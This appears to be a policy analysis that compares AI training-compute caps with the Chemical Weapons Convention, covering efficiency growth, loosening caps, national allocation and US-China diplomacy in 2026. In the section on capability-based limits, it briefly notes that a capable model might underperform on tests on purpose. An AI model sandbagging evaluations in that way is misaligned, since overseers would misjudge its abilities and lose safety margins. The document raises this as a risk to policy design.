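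Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when developers improve a model's design, choose better training data or find better ways to adjust its parameters. Suppose a developer needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score last year and needs 10²⁴ FLOP this year. Efficiency has tripled, and a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can now reach a score that previously required three times the cap.

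If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the value of a fixed cap *C* after *t* years, measured by today's methods, is:

value of the cap = C × gᵗ

With threefold annual growth, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. The formula works equally well for a per-run limit and a national cap.

Faster chips are a separate problem because they loosen a limit on the number of chips, such as the 32,000 at the licensed site in the earlier example, unless the treaty defines that limit by the chips' total speed. They do not loosen a cap expressed in FLOP, because they only reach the same cap sooner.

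#### Estimates of the growth rate

Researchers disagree widely about *g*, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, to show how accuracy at predicting text depended on a model's size, its training data and its year of release. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of about 5.3 to 1.8.

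An Epoch AI estimate from December 2025 implies that a fixed cap would become about 6 times as generous each year. The estimate ranges from 1, which would mean the cap never loosens, to 50.

In the same month a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a different quantity, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once a developer has reached it. The estimate was a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catching up may be easier than making the original advance because later developers know that it is possible, can copy published methods and can train on text written by the stronger model. Leading developers and those catching up could therefore see very different efficiency gains in the same year.

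The older estimate also measures only how well models predict text. Post-training can make a model much better at writing software or solving mathematical problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the estimate could miss some of the gains that matter most for safety.

### How quickly a compute cap would loosen

Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The time until a run at the limit could match Grok 4's is:

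t = ln(500) ÷ ln(g)

The table gives the result for each estimate.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap after one year | After two years | Time to match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Never |
| 3 (Ho and co-authors) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 6 (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 years |
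| 16 (low estimate for catching up) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years |
| 50 (top of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 years |
| 60 (high estimate for catching up) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

A larger target would not add much time. The informal estimate for Claude Mythos is 2.6 times Grok 4's figure, but at a growth rate of 3 times per year, matching it would take only about ten months longer.

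A training run at the limit could match less capable models much sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has released, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A run at their limit could match it after about 18 months if the growth rate is a factor of 3 a year, or after seven months if it is 16. They acknowledge that models trained at the limit could be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect. Even at the slowest of the three main estimates, two years of negotiation would allow ninefold growth.

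#### Would efficiency keep rising under a cap?

These calculations assume that gains would continue at the same rate even if nobody were allowed to train a large model. That assumption may not hold, because the estimates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their use of compute.

A cap could slow progress by forbidding the large-scale tests that developers sometimes need to find out whether a method works. Some methods may save a large share of the compute in a huge run but little in a small one. There may also be a limit to how much capability a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce, however good the methods become.

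On the other hand, many experiments need little compute, and past discoveries would remain available. Unless the rules prevented it, a developer could also use an existing model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to write training data for a much smaller one. It is therefore plausible that capped models could catch up quickly. Once they had, using existing models to write training data would help less, because none would be stronger than the capped models. The rates of 16 to 60 are therefore better evidence of how soon a capped run could match Grok 4 than of how soon one could far surpass it.

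### More potent chemicals

The one-tonne limit can also loosen, because it restricts weight regardless of toxicity. If chemists invented an agent ten times as deadly as VX, a state could lawfully hold ten times as many lethal doses in the same tonne.

The chemicals already on Schedule 1 vary widely in toxicity. The earlier calculation for the weakest super-toxic chemical used a lethal dose of 35 mg, while the smallest reported fatal dose of saxitoxin is 0.5 mg. A tonne of saxitoxin therefore contains about 70 times as many lethal doses as a tonne of the weaker chemical, though the comparison is rough because one figure is for injection and the other for swallowing.

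In practice a state would struggle to obtain even a kilogram of saxitoxin. According to the OPCW's fact sheet, one group processed about eight tonnes of clams to extract a single gram. Making the toxin in a laboratory is also difficult. A method published in 1977 took 17 steps and yielded 0.2 per cent, while one from 2006 took 19 steps and yielded 1.6 per cent. The yield rose eightfold in 29 years, or about 7 per cent a year.

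The one-tonne limit is also far below the Pentagon's estimate of a militarily disruptive amount. A tenfold increase in potency might reduce that estimate to between several tens and a hundred tons, still far above the limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would increase about tenfold in two years and about tenfold again in the next two.

### Ways to adjust a compute cap

A compute treaty could lower its cap on a set timetable, give an official body the power to lower it, restrict research into better methods, or limit what models can do.

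#### Scheduled reductions

A treaty could divide the cap by a fixed number every year. The main advantage is that the limit would tighten without further agreement, so a government that wanted to keep it loose would have to win a new negotiation.

The schedule for lowering the cap would have to be based on a guess about how fast efficiency will rise. If the cap fell by a factor of 3 a year but efficiency rose by a factor of 6, the limit would become twice as generous every year, and 32 times as generous after five years. If the cap fell by a factor of 6 a year but efficiency rose by only a factor of 3, the limit would be 32 times too strict after five years and would obstruct much harmless work.

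A falling cap would also become harder to enforce. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell by a factor of 3 a year would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, after about four years. After a little more than eight years it would reach 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 28 hours at half its maximum speed, so inspectors would have to search for single chips.

Starting with a lower cap would only postpone the problem. With threefold annual growth, a cap one hundred times lower would delay it by about four years.

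#### A body with the power to lower the cap

Officials could instead review the evidence and change the number as needed. They would have to act much faster than the OPCW's members did over the Novichoks, when 600 days passed between the first proposal and its entry into force. In that time, a fixed compute cap would have become about 6 times as generous with threefold annual growth, 19 times with sixfold growth and 95 times with sixteenfold growth.

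The emergency power in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be fast enough, provided the United States and China then agreed to keep the lower figure. Officials would get useful evidence from the code and data that developers submitted before monitored runs, but they would know less about methods that developers tested only in smaller runs.

The body could measure efficiency by having trusted engineers train a model to the same test score each year with the best available methods and count the FLOP. If the count fell from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³, the body would divide the cap by five. This would replace a forecast with a measurement, but developers would have a reason to hide improvements that would lower the cap. The engineers would also be doing the kind of research that an agreement might be meant to stop.

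#### Limits on research

The research ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues aims to slow the growth in efficiency itself. Without it, a fixed cap could not last for decades, as they intend, if efficiency kept growing at the estimated rates. For a 500-fold gap to last 20 years, efficiency could grow by no more than 36 per cent a year:

500^(1/20) ≈ 1.36

For 30 years, the maximum annual rate would be about 23 per cent, but even the lowest rate in Ho and co-authors' confidence interval is 80 per cent.

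A research ban might slow progress this much if it covered large companies and most specialists obeyed it, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. A new training method can fit on a few pages, and a small group could test early versions on ordinary equipment. Interviews and whistleblowers could expose an organised programme but would be less likely to uncover a few people working privately.

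The ban would also stop research with ordinary benefits. More efficient training makes models cheaper and uses less electricity, and the same discovery can improve both a hospital's diagnostic model and a general-purpose chatbot.

#### Limits based on capability

A treaty could forbid models with specified dangerous abilities, such as carrying out AI research without human help, however much compute their training used. Better training methods would not loosen such a limit, because it would apply to what a model can do.

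Developers may discover that a model is over the limit only after they have trained it, when someone could already steal or copy it. Testers can also miss an ability that users later bring out with better instructions or additional software, and a capable model might perform badly on purpose.

Capability tests would work better alongside a compute cap than as a replacement for it. Inspectors could test models during the runs that the cap allows, and a worrying result would be grounds to stop the run and lower the cap for everyone. The cap would still need to be low enough to leave a safety margin, so that the first worrying result came from a model people could control. Efficiency is growing by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 a year, so that margin could disappear in a few years or in a few months, and officials would not know in advance which.

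## Civilian demand and the division of the cap among states

Few people outside defence laboratories want the chemicals on Schedule 1. In 26 years, states withdrew less than three tonnes from their old stockpiles for permitted purposes, and 169 of the Convention's 193 members declare no production site. A sceptic can argue that governments accepted the one-tonne limit because they had to give up almost nothing. If so, the limit is a poor guide to rationing compute, on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

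The Convention's other two lists are a good test of this objection because they include dangerous chemicals that industry does need.

### Schedules 2 and 3

Members may make as much of these chemicals as they like for permitted purposes, but they must declare larger sites and open the largest to routine inspection. The thresholds in the OPCW's treaty text apply to each site's yearly amounts.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | National ceiling |
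|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an agent that causes delirium | 1 kg | 10 kg | None |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | None |
| Schedule 2: precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | None |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |

States report a site's Schedule 3 production in bands, and the top band starts above 100,000 tonnes a year. One site in that band would make more in a year than the 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in all declared arsenals combined.

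Members must also report national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. The OPCW already receives the figures it would need to enforce a national ceiling for these chemicals, but the treaty doesn't set one.

In 2023, 59 states traded about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, and 124 states traded about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, according to the OPCW. If each of the 193 members could acquire only one tonne of Schedule 3 chemicals a year, they could import at most 193 tonnes in total, or about 0.03 per cent of the 2023 Schedule 3 trade.

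Discrepancies in the trade records would also make a ceiling hard to enforce. In 2023, the two countries' reports disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 per cent), compared with one unmatched report among the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals.

The ceilings in the rules for these chemicals limit the inspectors. No site may receive more than two routine inspections a year under either schedule. A state's Schedule 3 sites and ordinary chemical plants may together receive at most 20 inspections a year, however many sites and plants it has. Inspectors must give five days' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 site, and they may stay for only 24 hours unless the state agrees to more.

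Civilian demand, as well as danger, helps explain why Schedule 1 has a ceiling and Schedule 3 has none. Armies have used phosgene as a weapon, but it is on Schedule 3 because industry makes it in large quantities. The comparison is imperfect, since a kilogram of phosgene is much less deadly than a kilogram of VX, a Schedule 1 chemical. Still, the sceptic is right that the Convention's negotiators capped chemicals with almost no civilian market and only monitored those with a large one.

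### The case for treating training as industry

On one view, training compute belongs with the Schedule 3 chemicals because it is an ordinary input to business. Companies use the same chips to train chatbots, improve search results and design drugs, and they are buying more every year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much four of the largest buyers expect to invest in 2026.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
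|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Bank of America estimates that the largest data centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

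This growth may not last. In a November survey reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Among customers, however, none of the 180 senior technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

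A government that capped AI training would have to deal with AI companies, their investors and their customers, whereas the Convention's negotiators only had to satisfy drug companies, which needed a few kilograms of Schedule 1 chemicals.

On this view, a treaty should regulate AI training as the Convention regulates Schedule 3 chemicals. Developers might have to declare training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and accept inspections for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the size of a run would have no upper limit. The European Union's AI Act already requires notification at the lower threshold.

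### The case for capping only the largest runs

The investment totals greatly overstate what a training cap would affect, because they cover all of the companies' buildings and equipment, including the chips used to answer customers' questions. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict inference or the smaller runs that produce most specialised models.

A rough calculation shows the difference. The informal estimate for Claude Mythos assumes 200,000 H100s. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost:

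200,000 ÷ 16 × $500,000 ≈ $6.3 billion

This is less than 1 per cent of what the four companies expect to invest in 2026. Buildings, networks and electricity would add to the cost, but the developer needs the chips for only three months and can then use them for other work.

By this reasoning, the Convention caps only a few products of chemistry, not chemistry as a whole, and a treaty could likewise cap a few very large training runs. The two approaches can also work together. One of the main aims of OPCW inspections at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants is to check that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. AI inspectors could similarly visit data centres that have no limit on ordinary work and look for runs above the ceiling.

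This is a good answer to the claim that a cap would shut down the AI industry, but it doesn't show that the largest runs have little civilian use. A run can be a small part of a company's costs and still be the main reason people buy its product. The largest runs produce the models that developers sell at the highest prices, and much of the spending on inference depends on customers wanting those models.

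The strength of the answer also depends on where the limit is set. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per run would affect only a handful of developers, who would probably object loudly but have few allies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would affect ordinary commercial work.

Better training methods would soften the cap's effect. If officials lowered a cap only as fast as efficiency rose, developers could still train every model that the previous year's cap allowed, and only more capable models would be out of reach. The size of that loss depends on what those models would have done, which nobody knows in advance.

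A national cap would be harder to defend on these grounds than a per-run limit, because small runs would also count toward a country's total. Drafters could exempt small runs, but the Convention exempts small laboratories only from declarations and inspections, so their chemicals still count toward the one-tonne limit. A compute exemption would probably have to remove small runs from the total to protect ordinary users.

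#### Room below the limit

The one-tonne limit may never have stopped anyone from doing lawful work. A compute cap could also start well above current use, which would make it easier to accept. But demand would soon catch up. If a country's cap were 50 per cent above its present training and its use grew by 84 per cent a year, like the four companies' spending, it would reach the cap in about eight months:

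ln(1.5) ÷ ln(1.84) ≈ 0.67 years

Spending is only a rough guide to training compute, but the example shows how quickly a generous cap could become binding. From then on, every FLOP one developer used would be unavailable to others, and governments would have a reason to fight over their shares.

### Three ways to divide the cap

The Convention allows every member one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. China and Malta have the same limit, which causes no trouble because neither needs more. How a compute cap is divided among states would matter much more if the cap were binding.

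Suppose 100 countries together use 10²⁸ FLOP a year to train AI and agree to halve that amount. Country A uses 60 per cent of the total, B uses 30 per cent, C uses 9 per cent and the other 97 countries together use 1 per cent. The table shows each country's yearly allowance in FLOP if the countries divide the new total equally or in proportion to their current use.

| Country | Present training | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
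|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| B | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| C | 9 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Each of the other 97 | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ |

#### Equal shares

Country A would have to cut its training compute by more than 99 per cent, while each of the 97 smaller countries could increase theirs fiftyfold. Few of the smaller countries would have enough chips to do so. If they carried on as before, the world would use about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year for training, 5 per cent of what the treaty allowed. No country could lawfully complete a training run even a fifth as large as Grok 4's within one year.

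Negotiators could make equal shares easier for A by raising each share to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the treaty would then allow 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP worldwide, 30 times the present amount. Unused allowances do little harm under the Convention, but unused compute allowances would be large enough to attract developers from countries that had used up their own.

#### Proportional shares

If every country halved its training, A, B and C would stay in the same order. Country A would probably prefer this division. B would be agreeing to stay second permanently, and the other 97 countries would have almost no chance of developing an industry of their own.

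The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used this kind of division. It limited Japan's battleships and battlecruisers to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage, roughly in line with existing fleets. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

Proportional shares would also reward countries for training more before the treaty took effect. Governments could reduce this incentive by choosing a past year as the baseline, but nobody measured national training accurately then. They might have to base shares on the number of chips instead, which would favour countries that use most of their chips for inference.

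A compromise would guarantee each country a minimum. Giving the 97 smaller countries 10²⁵ FLOP each would take up 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the total, and the rest could go to A, B and C in proportion to their training.

#### One shared allowance

An international body could instead hold the whole 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and decide who may use it, perhaps by auction. At $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the auction would raise $5 billion a year, or $50 million for each country if the body divided the money equally. Country A's developers would pay $3 billion for the amount of training that proportional shares would allow them.

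At that price, the richest developers would barely notice the cost, and countries without an AI industry would at least receive an income. But an auction could let A's developers buy the whole allowance. Because it would limit the world's training without limiting any one country's, it would not reassure governments that fear a rival will pull ahead. The body could cap each country's purchases, but members would then still have to negotiate national shares.

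A treaty could also assign the allowance by purpose, favouring medical research over general-purpose models, or give all of it to one joint laboratory. Both options would give a few officials a great deal of power, and the governments with the most to lose would want a veto.

The Convention doesn't let members trade their unused allowances. If one member makes a kilogram of sarin and ships it to another, the kilogram counts towards both countries' annual limits.

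### Companies that train in several countries

If an American developer rents chips in Singapore, a treaty with national caps must specify which country's cap the training counts against. Inspectors can check the chips' location more easily than the developer's nationality. But if training counted against the cap of the country where the chips are, and each country had an equal share, Country A's developers could build data centres in the 97 smaller countries and use up to 97 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 4.85 × 10²⁷ FLOP there. A treaty meant to cut A's training by 99 per cent could then move most of it abroad.

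Counting a training run against the cap of the developer's home country would stop developers from avoiding that cap simply by training abroad. But a developer could still create a foreign subsidiary, or pay an independent company to train the model and then buy it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine contracts and ownership as well as chips.

The American government already has a similar problem with its export controls, because controlling where chips are shipped has not been enough to control who uses them. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

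A compute treaty could borrow the Convention's double counting by counting each training run against the caps of both the country where the chips are and the developer's home country, so developers would gain nothing by training abroad. But countries hosting foreign developers would use up allowances that their own universities and companies might need.

### States with no frontier developer

The 169 members without a Schedule 1 production site lose almost nothing under the one-tonne limit, and they gain some protection from neighbours who might otherwise build an arsenal. A compute cap would offer them similar protection against dangerous models. But their hospitals, companies and schools use models that other countries train, so they would share the losses if a cap slowed improvements or raised prices, even though they had no say in how developers used the allowance.

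Under proportional shares, each of the 97 smaller countries in the example would receive about as much compute as 16 H100s can provide in a year. Their governments are unlikely to see that as a serious offer. Equal shares would give them more compute than they could use, and they would be strongly tempted to rent out the surplus.

Such a country might therefore gain more from a close relationship with a chip supplier than from an allowance of its own. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and strengthening supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for cooperation. A compute treaty could offer a comparable benefit by letting only members buy advanced chips. The Convention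 similarly allows its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another.

### American and Chinese positions in late 2026

President Donald Trump has ruled out the kind of agreement a cap would require. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said AI needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone "control or stifle" the technology. Korea JoongAng Daily reported the remarks in *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.

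Trump's government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The commitments do not limit how much compute a company may use, and nobody can enforce them in court.

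The United States and China have nevertheless been talking about AI. They had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later they agreed to continue it. The White House said the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described both a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

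By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the U.S.-China AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A cap would require far more information than these incident reports, even when there had been no incident.

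The main result of Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum safety rules but does not describe them. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even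 as trade, tech disputes linger*.

These agreements could build habits of communication that later talks would need, but so far they restrict how governments use AI, not how much AI they train. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support.

Rivalry between the United States and China would make any division of a cap hard to negotiate. Bessent says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Equal shares would end that lead, and China would probably refuse proportional shares because they would preserve it. Bessent believes China is probably many years behind in chips, and the Chinese government is trying to build its own supply. A baseline set in 2026 would tie China's allowance to its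 computing capacity at the time when American export controls had limited that capacity most.
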